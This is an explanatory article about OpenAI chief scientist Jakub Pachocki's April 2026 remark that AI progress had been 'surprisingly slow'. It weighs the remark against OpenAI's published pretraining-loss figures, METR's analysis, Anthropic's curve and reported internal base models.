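# "Surprisingly slow": the OpenAI chief scientist's April 2026 remark on AI progress, and the evidence for and against it

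## What Pachocki said, and what his words leave open

On 23 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released a new language model, GPT-5.5. On a press call with other executives that day, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the last two years had been "surprisingly slow" and that significant improvements were on the way. His remark bears on how fast AI is improving and whether the pace is rising or falling, which matters to anyone planning around the technology.

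The remark also struck people as odd. Natural 20 (2026), an AI newsletter, listed some of the models that had appeared in those two years, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos, and expressed surprise that OpenAI's chief scientist could call such a period slow.

### The words and how reporters passed them on

Natural 20 quotes Pachocki's remark as: "I would say, like, I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow." The fullest account of its context is in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, which opens with a report of the press call. In that report, Pachocki first forecasts "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", then says he expects "the pace of AI capabilities improvement to keep increasing". His remark about past progress comes last, and this version has "the last few years"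 instead of "the last two years".

The difference is small, but it matters because "a few years" could reach back to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and a period that includes GPT-4 is harder to call slow. Two years is probably right, since AI News also reports it and the stray "like" in Natural 20's version suggests a transcript rather than a paraphrase. That puts the start of the period at about April 2024.

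Other outlets changed more. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, gives no dates, and the article's first paragraph has "recent AI progress" where Pachocki had "the last two years". "AI progress" is a reasonable gloss, since he had just been talking about AI capabilities, but "recent" is a worse substitution. A reader who sees only the headline will probably think of a slowdown in the spring of 2026, whereas Pachocki was telling reporters to expect the pace to increase. AI News wrote that the last two years of model progress "had felt" slow, which makes his statement sound slightly more like an impression than it was.

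### Who he is

Pachocki is a Polish computer scientist, born in 1991, with a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. He has led research at OpenAI since 2017 and became chief scientist on 14 May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left. When OpenAI (2024) announced the promotion, it credited him with directing the development of GPT-4 and OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, and with basic research on large-scale reinforcement learning (a training method explained below).

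That date is worth noticing. The two years he called slow are, give or take three weeks, his own time in the job.

His main project in the spring of 2026 was to automate part of that job. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he was working towards an AI "research intern" that could take over tasks that would take a person a few days. He told *MIT Technology Review* that AI could already do in a weekend experiments that used to take him a week to code, though he would not yet let it design a complex system by itself. So he was watching AI progress both as a manager and as a fairly demanding user, although he had not even used autocomplete a year earlier.

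### How OpenAI makes a model

The remark is hard to weigh without some idea of how these systems come about, because "progress" can happen at more than one stage.

The first stage is pretraining. A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every point in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The model learns grammar, geography and arithmetic without being taught them directly, to the extent that they help with prediction.

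The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Someone who types in a question may get an answer or four more questions, because lists of questions are also common in its training text.

Everything after that is post-training. Part of it is showing the model examples of good answers. Another part, which has grown very large since 2024, is reinforcement learning, or RL. The model attempts a task many times, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a programming job with automatic tests. A grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the ones that scored well.

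A company makes a reasoning model by doing a great deal of this training and letting the model write out a long chain of working before it answers. The model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, all in text. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September 2026, that the first results that convinced him this would scale came in mid-2023, from an internal project named RLSlow. He describes the method as letting pretrained models form their own chains of thought, which means that RL depends on a base model that already exists. The Decoder notes in its report on the remark that OpenAI built the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on top of GPT-4o.

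A company can therefore release much better products for a year or two by doing more and better post-training on an old base model. It can also work on a new base model for a long time without users seeing any of it.

| Date | Model | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | The model behind the first version of ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | A much stronger successor, developed under Pachocki's direction |
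| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | A cheaper GPT-4 that could take in longer documents |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | A faster model for text, images and sound; later the base for the o-series |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI's first public reasoning model |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | A very large model without reasoning training |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Stronger reasoning models that could also use tools such as web search |
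| August 2025 | GPT-5 | A quick model and a reasoning model in one product |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | An update, with new safeguards against misuse for hacking |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | The direct predecessor of GPT-5.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The model OpenAI was launching when Pachocki made the remark |

Eight of the eleven rows fall within Pachocki's two years, and the last three within five months. This doesn't refute him, because the number of releases depends on how a company packages its work. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) described the models of this period as evolving through continuous, incremental updates. Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded on the call that there were now so many releases that people probably found it hard to tell them apart.

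### One claim about the past

Pachocki made one claim about the past and two about the future. The claim about the past lacks two things needed to check it.

First, Pachocki did not say what had been slow, or whether he meant OpenAI or the whole field. One could measure progress by how well base models predict text, how models score on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks), or how much useful work people get out of them, and these need not improve together. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, a podcast conversation with Pachocki, discusses maths and physics benchmarks as stand-ins for general intelligence. On the evening of the launch, Brockman told Key Context that all the benchmarks were saturated, meaning that models already scored near the top, and that the real metric was whether the models helped people. He overstated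 the saturation, since OpenAI's launch table that day had GPT-5.5 at 35.4% on the hardest tier of one maths benchmark, but his remark shows how differently two people on the same call could measure progress.

A model's usefulness can jump even when its ability does not. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works at OpenAI, says he thinks progress is "quite continuous", but that a model has to reach a certain reliability before people can hand work over to it. He puts that threshold at around December. Brockman likewise called the change in AI coding before and after December "night and day". Someone who judged progress by using the models would report a long flat stretch and then a leap, even if the underlying capability had climbed steadily, as Dubois thinks. Pachocki might have had something else in mind. In *An Alien Mind* he says that current methods improve abilities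 that are easy to measure faster than abilities that are hard to quantify. If he cares mostly about the second kind, he could find progress slow even in models whose scores were rising fast.

The second missing thing is a baseline for "surprisingly". Slow compared with what? There are two readings that evidence can test:

- Slow compared with earlier years. Pick a measure, draw its trend before April 2024 and after, and see whether the line got flatter.
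- Slow compared with what was expected. Find forecasts that people wrote down in advance, and see whether the results fell short of them.

The remark can be false on one reading and true on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some index of ability rose by 5 points a year before April 2024 and by 8 points a year afterwards. The remark is false on the first reading, since progress sped up. But it is true on the second reading if the people at OpenAI had expected 15 points a year.

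Pachocki's wording fits the second reading better, because "surprisingly" refers to expectations. And if he expected the pace to *keep* increasing, as Key Context reports, then it must have been increasing already, which is hard to reconcile with the last two years having been slower than the ones before. His answer was unscripted, though, so its grammar is limited evidence.

The second reading is hard to test because Pachocki's expectations are not on record. The closest evidence is a passage in *An Alien Mind* about the night after the RLSlow results came in. He writes that he and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetimes. That timeframe is too broad to show what he expected by 2026. But the passage does suggest that by the spring of 2024 he had known for months about a method that most of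 the world would first see that September, so he may well have expected more by 2026 than outside forecasters did. Their predictions can be checked, but they are only a rough substitute for his.

A third reading of the remark is that progress has been slow compared with what is coming. Brockman may have had something like this in mind when he said, in a podcast that The Decoder quotes, that GPT-5.5 was the result of two years of research and "in many ways" a beginning. On this reading, the remark is true only if the forecasts are, so it isn't a separate claim about the past.

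### Two claims about the future

The forecasts have no dates. "Short term" and "medium term" could mean three months and a year, or one year and five. Key Context asked Brockman about "medium term" a few hours after the call, and he didn't give a date either. He said that OpenAI had done one previously impossible thing every year, that this was not stopping, and that every part of the pipeline was getting better.

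Other statements hint at what Pachocki meant by the short and medium term. Brockman also told Key Context that OpenAI decides how much computing power to buy based on the capabilities it expects in six, 12 and 18 months. Before the launch, he had claimed a "line of sight to much better models coming this year", as Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Heath (2026), who was on the press call, reports in *I asked OpenAI's research leaders if AI will take their jobs* that the company had two public research goals, an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. The short term may correspond to the first goal and the medium term to the second. This is a guess, but I think it is a natural one because the intern was Pachocki's main project.

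Pachocki was also vague about the size of the improvements. Calling some "pretty significant" and others "extremely significant" does little more than rank them, and almost any new model would meet the first description. His sentence about pace is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If the trend in some agreed measure flattened after April 2026, he would have been mistaken about that measure.

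### A product launch, and an insider

Pachocki was speaking on a call to promote the launch of GPT-5.5. Brockman called the model "a new class of intelligence" on the same call, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) uses that phrase in its subtitle, above a table in which the model beats GPT-5.4 on every test. Further down, a passage on cybersecurity calls it "an incremental but important step". Describing past progress as slow and future progress as fast suits a launch, because it presents the new product as the turning point.

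OpenAI also had a reason to want such a story that week. Anthropic had released its latest model seven days earlier, and OpenAI executives had called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). In *Fortune*, Goldman described a growing view on social media that OpenAI was losing ground with consumers and had fallen behind Anthropic in the competition for business customers. OpenAI was also committing huge sums to computing power, and a promise of "extremely significant" improvements helps justify that spending.

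The tone of the call was also measured in places. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026) quotes Brockman calling the model a real step forward, "but it is one step, and we expect to see many". The commercial motive explains the two forecasts much better than it explains the remark about the past. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and most of them had seen only the previous two years or so of OpenAI's research. A marketing department would be unlikely to call that work "surprisingly slow". A chief scientist who says this about his own tenure probably believes it.

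As chief scientist, Pachocki can also see evidence that outsiders can't, including failed training runs, base models that never become products, and results months before anyone publishes them. In *An Alien Mind* he bases his expectation of further fast progress on "internal results" but gives no figures for them. Without figures, outsiders can do little more than consider who is speaking and what he stands to gain. They have more evidence about past progress, because OpenAI later published a record of how well its base models had predicted text over these years.

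## OpenAI's own record: how well its base models predict text

OpenAI kept its base models' pretraining losses private until 22 November 2026, seven months after the remark. Pachocki (2026) then published, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss of each of 13 released models, starting with GPT-3.5, and of one model that was still internal. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, measures how badly a base model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better.

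Pachocki published the numbers because he wants AI companies to adopt pretraining loss as a common measure, partly so that they can agree on limits to development. This purpose was unrelated to what he had told reporters in April. He wrote that publishing the numbers "took some consideration" because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. A company has little reason to take that risk to publish made-up figures. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test, because the test text is the company's own code.

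Ordinary benchmarks become outdated too quickly to compare models over four years. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), relays Pachocki's example that today's tests would reveal almost nothing about GPT-2 or GPT-3, while models of GPT-4's time already scored close to full marks on tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era. Pretraining loss puts models from 2022 and 2026 on the same scale, which is necessary for assessing the first reading of the remark (slow compared with earlier years).

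### From probabilities to a loss

To score a base model, a researcher has it predict each token of a text in turn and keeps only the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The researcher gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

The next step is to take the natural logarithm of each of these probabilities, flip the sign, and average the results over the whole text:

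L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, Σ is the sum over all of them, and p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The lower the probability the model gave to the correct token, the more that token adds.

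Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 5%. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 3.00. Their sum is 4.02, and dividing by the four tokens gives a loss of about 1.00.

Three quarters of the total comes from the last token, to which the model assigned a probability of only 5%. So the loss depends heavily on the tokens a model predicts poorly. If a better model assigned that token 10%, and nothing else changed, the loss would drop from 1.00 to 0.83. That drop is slightly larger than OpenAI's improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

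The penalty for a hard token has no upper limit. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

Perplexity expresses the same information as e^L, where e is about 2.718. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among two and a half options. The reciprocal of perplexity, e^−L, is the typical probability the model gave to the right token. "Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is the N-th root of the product of all N probabilities. In the four-token example, the geometric mean is 37% and the ordinary average is 56%, because the one bad guess lowers the geometric mean much more.

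GPT-4's published loss of roughly 0.91 converts to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token. The published loss of roughly 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) converts to about 47%.

A gain of seven percentage points in three and a half years may look small because it is an average over every token the model predicts, including many that were already easy. The gain can also be measured as compression. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, using few bits for the tokens it rated likely and many for those it rated unlikely. A million tokens of code take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

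The loss can't fall to zero, because every text contains some choices that can't be predicted. A programmer naming a variable might pick "count", "total" or "n", and no amount of training will let a model always predict which. These choices set a minimum loss. Nobody knows what that minimum is for OpenAI's test, so it is hard to say how much of the possible improvement a fall of 0.01 represents. The closer the loss already is to the minimum, the larger the share.

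The loss also does not measure anything a model gains after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 therefore count as one point on OpenAI's chart, although o1 was much better at mathematics.

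### Fourteen base models

OpenAI tested all of the models on the same part of its internal codebase, which it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞 lists every value on the chart. OpenAI does not state which logarithm it used, so the news site assumes the natural one, as is usual in machine learning, and so does the last column below. If that assumption is wrong, every loss is off by the same factor, but the curve keeps its shape.

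| Date on the chart | Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37.3% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40.1% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 40.3% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o / o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 / 5.1 | 0.893 | 40.9% |
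| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 41.1% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex / 5.4 | 0.871 | 41.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 42.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 43.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 45.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The chart dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, eight months before most people first used it in ChatGPT. Models that share a point presumably share a base model. If so, o3 was built on GPT-4.1's base model, whereas The Decoder had reported that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. The two bases are only 0.002 apart, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

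The scores barely changed between GPT-4 (0.913, March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (0.888, December 2025). The typical probability of the right token rose by one percentage point in those 33 months. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

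The exception is GPT-4.5, which reached 0.876 in February 2025. OpenAI's later models did not beat that for a year, and GPT-4.1, released two months after GPT-4.5, was back at 0.902. So OpenAI trained a better predictor in the middle of the flat stretch but built its next products on weaker ones. This gives some support to Raschka, who reads the chart as evidence that pretraining never hit a plateau and was merely boring next to reinforcement learning. The pattern is hard to explain if pretraining had stopped working, but it fits the idea that models with a lower loss had become too expensive to sell.

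The loss then fell by 0.040 between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, more than it had in the previous 33 months. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes GPT-5.5 as similar to GPT-4.5, which is more than a year older. That slightly overrates GPT-4.5, whose loss is 0.028 higher. This gap is slightly wider than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4, with a loss of 0.871, is a closer match for GPT-4.5.

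This record fits Pachocki's remark rather well, and it reconciles the slow two years with his forecast that the pace would "keep" increasing. OpenAI's loss was almost flat for about 20 of the 24 months he was describing, but had begun to fall quickly by the time he spoke. GPT-5.5 was the second model in a row to show this faster fall. Pachocki didn't mention pretraining loss on the call, as far as the reports show. But in November he called progress on better compressors "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI", so he probably had these numbers in mind in April.

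If so, "two years" is too short. The flat stretch began after GPT-4, in the spring of 2023, about 13 months before the period he named. Key Context's version of the remark, which says "the last few years", would fit the chart better.

### How sharp the change was

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, quantified the change two days after OpenAI published its data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the 13 released models by date, leaving out the internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. This kind of fit tries different dates for the break and keeps the one that puts the lines closest to the points.

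The best-fitting break in the trend came in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend lines, and Cotra and Denain give a range of roughly four to ten.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score is about 0.15 lower than GPT-4's. A fall of that size would take OpenAI 6.8 years at the old rate (0.15 ÷ 0.022) and eleven and a half months at the new rate (0.15 ÷ 0.156 = 0.96 years). If the old rate had held after GPT-4, OpenAI would have reached GPT-6.2 Astra's score around the start of 2030 instead of in November 2026.

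Cotra and Denain's single slow line for 2022 to 2025 averages over two quite different periods. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.073 in a year. A straight line through the eight models before 2026 slopes down by 0.022 a year, as METR found, but without GPT-3.5 the slope is only about 0.010. The loss therefore fell quickly up to GPT-4, changed very little for nearly three years, and fell quickly again from early 2026. The single line makes the first fall look much slower than it was, and the change in the middle period faster.

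METR's fit can't be used to check whether the two years from April 2024 were slow compared with the years before, because its break comes in February 2026. A simple alternative is to compare OpenAI's newest base models at two-year intervals. The newest was GPT-3.5 in April 2022, at 0.986, and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, at 0.909. In April 2026 it was GPT-5.4, at 0.871, until GPT-5.5 launched that month, at 0.848.

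| Two years to | Start | End | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 0.986 | 0.909 | 0.077 |
| April 2026, just before the launch | 0.909 | 0.871 | 0.038 |
| April 2026, counting GPT-5.5 | 0.909 | 0.848 | 0.061 |

By this count the two years were slower than the two before them, by half without GPT-5.5 and by a fifth with it. The remark holds on the first reading, but only just, and it depends on GPT-4, which accounted for almost all of the earlier fall in loss. Pachocki's two years were fast compared with the single year before them. From April 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to April 2024, the loss fell by only 0.004.

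### Whether the curve is real

There are only thirteen points, and the steep line is fitted to just five of them. Without the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss still falls by about 0.10 a year across the three remaining models of 2026, between four and five times the earlier rate. But three or five points are too few to establish the exact multiple, or whether the fall is a straight line at all. The loss may have dropped in a few large steps, one for each new base model, in which case the slope of the line wouldn't describe any single step.

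The dates are also a weakness. METR plotted the models by release date, but a base model can be finished months before release, and the delay varies between models. If OpenAI trained several of these models well before releasing them, the true curve bent earlier and more gently. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.127 over 11 months of releases. If the training behind those releases spanned 18 months, the loss fell by 0.085 a year, which is still almost four times the old rate. The span would have to be nearly six years to match the old rate, so better dates could make the break earlier and more gradual but could not remove it.

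For the same reason, the flat stretch is weaker evidence than it seems of what happened inside OpenAI. The chart includes only released models and one internal model, so it would leave out a failed run or a good base model that OpenAI judged too costly to serve.

OpenAI also admits that it tested on only a small amount of text, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. A small sample makes each value less certain, but OpenAI used the same sample for every model. Any files that are unusually hard to predict raise every model's loss, so most of the error cancels when comparing models. A difference of 0.127 is almost certainly not noise, though a difference of 0.002, like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, may well be.

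Changes to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the chart more. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, lists this kind of problem as a weakness of perplexity, which can be lowered just by changing the size of the vocabulary.

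The new tokenizer had about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it could cover the same text with fewer, longer ones. Suppose it cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens (the true figure is unknown). A model that predicted the whole file as well as before would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise by about 5%. On GPT-4's scale, GPT-4o's 0.904 would become 0.859. The improvement since GPT-4 would then be 0.054 instead of 0.009, and the flat stretch would begin in May 2024 instead of March 2023.

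That would fit Pachocki's wording, since May 2024 is almost exactly when his two years start. It would also make the contrast with earlier years much stronger. But it is a guess about a correction that OpenAI may already have made.

A tokenizer change is unlikely to have caused the 2026 drop in loss. To lower the loss from 0.888 to 0.761 without any real improvement, OpenAI would have had to adopt a tokenizer that split the same code into about 17% more tokens. The earlier change produced fewer tokens. The loss also fell in five steps over five releases, which a single tokenizer change would not explain.

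Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about risks from AI, raised the most serious doubt, which is that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely. Ivanov links to a more specific version of the concern. OpenAI tested its models on code, and companies have focused more on code when training recent models. A base model that sees more code in training will predict code better, but not necessarily a history book or a medical paper. In that case, the steep line would reflect a change in OpenAI's priorities rather than a general advance.

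There is good reason to take this seriously. Held-out text always consists of particular kinds of language, and *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a model fits 546 of them. OpenAI's test covers only one narrow kind, the code of a single company. Raschka also gives "how much code to put in the training mix" as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. A company that was selling coding tools and using them to speed up its own research would have increased the share of code.

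Ivanov tested the worry on 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well the base model behind each one predicted three mixtures of text: web pages, code, and a miscellaneous set. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the scores for differences between tokenizers. Base models that predicted code well generally predicted the other two mixtures well too, and Ivanov concluded that the choice of code probably matters little.

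Ivanov's result supports OpenAI's case but doesn't settle it. His models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a much larger model predicts nearly everything better than a small one. This alone would produce a strong correlation. Ord's worry is that a single company may shift its training towards code from one year to the next, which a correlation across companies and sizes could easily miss. Ivanov also found that individual datasets matched each other less closely than his mixtures did, and OpenAI's codebase is more like an individual dataset.

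A second reply comes from a criticism of METR. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls METR's main plot "clickbaity" for leaving out context, since the bend lines up with what people in the field already knew about OpenAI's pretraining troubles and their end. That match is also evidence that the bend is real, because an artifact of the test would not be expected to appear at about the same time as a change that outsiders had heard about from other sources. METR puts the break in February 2026, and gw dates the change to about March.

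Ord may still be right about part of the fall. If OpenAI did put more code into training, that explains some of the 0.156 a year, and a test on ordinary prose would show a slower fall. Only a very large shift toward code could explain a sevenfold change, though, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same chart for another kind of text.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published its own. Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was responding in kind. Kaplan's article shows the two companies' curves in a pair of charts, and the loss falls over time in both.

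In an update to METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain write that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. In the years before 2026, Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's barely changed, which may be part of the reason.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared directly to see which company is ahead. The two companies used different test texts, and the text affects the loss at least as much as the model does. Code is full of brackets that have to close and names that repeat, so the same base model will have a far lower loss on code than on a novel. The companies' tokenizers also differ, so a token covers a different amount of text at each company. And a test drawn from a company's own files may resemble the text that company trains on, which would lower its models' loss relative to a rival's.

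Even the slopes are hard to compare as numbers, because the same improvement in a model can lower the loss by 0.05 on one text and by 0.15 on another. Readers can still compare whether each company's curve changed direction, and roughly when. This depends on comparing a company's new models with its old ones. Don't Worry About the Vase had asked Anthropic and Google to publish their values for that purpose, even if nobody could compare them across companies at first.

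Anthropic's curve helps to answer Ord's question of whether a quirk of OpenAI's codebase explains the bend in OpenAI's curve. If a second company's loss also fell faster in 2026, on a different test, such a quirk is less likely to explain the whole bend. However, both companies were competing to sell coding tools and could have shifted their training in the same direction.

It is also unclear whether Pachocki was talking about OpenAI or the whole field. On pretraining, the evidence supports him much better if he meant OpenAI. Its base models hardly got better at predicting text from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025, while those of Anthropic, a smaller rival, improved over much of that time. If Anthropic could keep lowering its loss, pretraining could still improve models, and OpenAI's lack of progress was probably due to what OpenAI was doing.

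## Why OpenAI's pretraining stalled and then sped up

OpenAI has never published a full history of its base models between 2023 and 2026. Its staff have described parts of it, and journalists have reported others. Outsiders have inferred much of the rest from prices, release dates and tests on the finished models, so some of this history is much less certain than the loss figures.

### One base model for a year and a half

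GPT-4o came out in May 2024, just as Pachocki's two years began, and OpenAI kept building on it for a long time. Some forum commenters argue that o1, GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all go back to the same original training run, with newer text added later.

Their best evidence comes from a forum member who asked each model when various people had died, then plotted its accuracy by month of death. Accuracy drops towards the end of a model's training data, but each curve also has other dips, which can help identify models from the same pretraining run. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a dip for deaths in late 2023. GPT-5.2 doesn't have that dip, so it probably came from a different run.

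The loss figures OpenAI later published fit this reading. In the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss fell by only 0.011. So small a drop is easier to explain if OpenAI was updating one base model than if it trained several new ones and barely improved each time. If the commenters are right, OpenAI's main products relied on a single pretraining run from May 2024 until GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025, which is most of the period Pachocki called slow.

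OpenAI could let pretraining stall because reinforcement learning was working so well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A company with limited chips and researchers tends to put them where they produce the most improvement. After the RLSlow results of mid-2023, OpenAI's leaders had reason to shift their attention to reinforcement learning early. Raschka recalls that most of the field's attention was also on reinforcement learning in 2025.

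Many people at the time also thought that bigger pretraining runs no longer helped any company. In December 2024 Willison (2024) described a "new dominant narrative" that model scaling was dead, because none of the big companies had made a convincing leap since GPT-4. The proposed replacement was inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question, for example by letting it reason first. Anthropic's falling loss in those years shows that bigger pretraining runs still helped at least one company.

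### GPT-4.5 and the shortage of good text

OpenAI did train a much larger base model in this period, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models, reports what the GPT-4.5 team said about the training run.

Part of the difficulty was engineering. The systems OpenAI had used for GPT-4 could not handle the new model, so the team had to spread the training over several clusters of computers and cope with new kinds of failure. A rare bug in a routine for adding up numbers silently made some results wrong, and the team took a long time to find it.

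The other problem was data. The team said it was "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce", meaning that computing power had grown faster than the supply of good new text. It estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. It expected future progress to come from many small improvements in data efficiency, "10% here 20% there". Seven successive 10% improvements would nearly double efficiency, but users don't benefit from them until the company trains a new base model that includes them.

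According to Weights & Biases, the team mainly measured progress by loss on text it kept out of training, including OpenAI's own code. Pachocki published this kind of test in November 2026. OpenAI's leaders could therefore see the flat stretch as it happened, which makes it more likely that Pachocki had it in mind in April.

gw calls it basically common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before GPT-5.5, and links to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries. GPT-4.5 doesn't fit that description very well, because OpenAI did scale up. What it failed to do was turn the larger model into a lasting product, or into the base of a reasoning model that it released.

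### Shallotpeat, Garlic and Spud

In late 2025, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported on two internal efforts to fix pretraining. The first, codenamed Shallotpeat, may have followed an earlier attempt that failed completely. The second, Garlic, was meant to answer Google's recent gains. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had solved key pretraining problems while developing Garlic. He also said it had improved on its "previous best" and "much larger" model, GPT-4.5.

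OpenAI has not confirmed which products these codenames became. Forum commenters have guessed that Shallotpeat was GPT-5.2 and that Garlic was GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. They note that Garlic was reportedly still in post-training on 2 December 2025 and that GPT-5.2 came out nine days later, which is very little time to finish and test a model.

The loss chart gives a better reason to believe them. Chen claimed that Garlic beat GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.2 has a higher loss, at 0.888, but GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are slightly lower, at 0.871. So if Garlic itself became a product, GPT-5.3-Codex is the first released model that fits Chen's description.

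This also helps reconcile conflicting accounts. When GPT-5.5 came out, it was usually described as OpenAI's first new base model since GPT-4.5. But Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss figures start improving with GPT-5.3, two months earlier.

A company can train a base model from scratch or continue training an existing one on newer or better text, a stage known as mid-training, and either result might be called new. The test about recent deaths suggests that something went wrong in GPT-5.2's mid-training. The model does very badly on deaths from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although it should have seen text from that period, and GPT-5.4 does much better on part of that period. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 may therefore have used a repaired version of GPT-5.2's base. If so, GPT-5.5 could still be the first large model since GPT-4.5 that OpenAI trained from scratch.

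That would make both accounts true, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. The evidence does show that pretraining improved before GPT-5.5. The loss fell by 0.017 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, slightly more than in the 19 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had therefore fixed at least part of its problem around the end of 2025, as Chen was saying at the time.

Spud was the codename of GPT-5.5. OpenAI charged twice as much for it as for GPT-5.4, which suggests a larger model. A press report from 24 March 2026 said that Spud had only recently finished pretraining, and OpenAI released it 30 days later. That would leave very little time for reinforcement learning and safety tests, so either pretraining ended earlier than the report implied or OpenAI had become much faster at the later stages.

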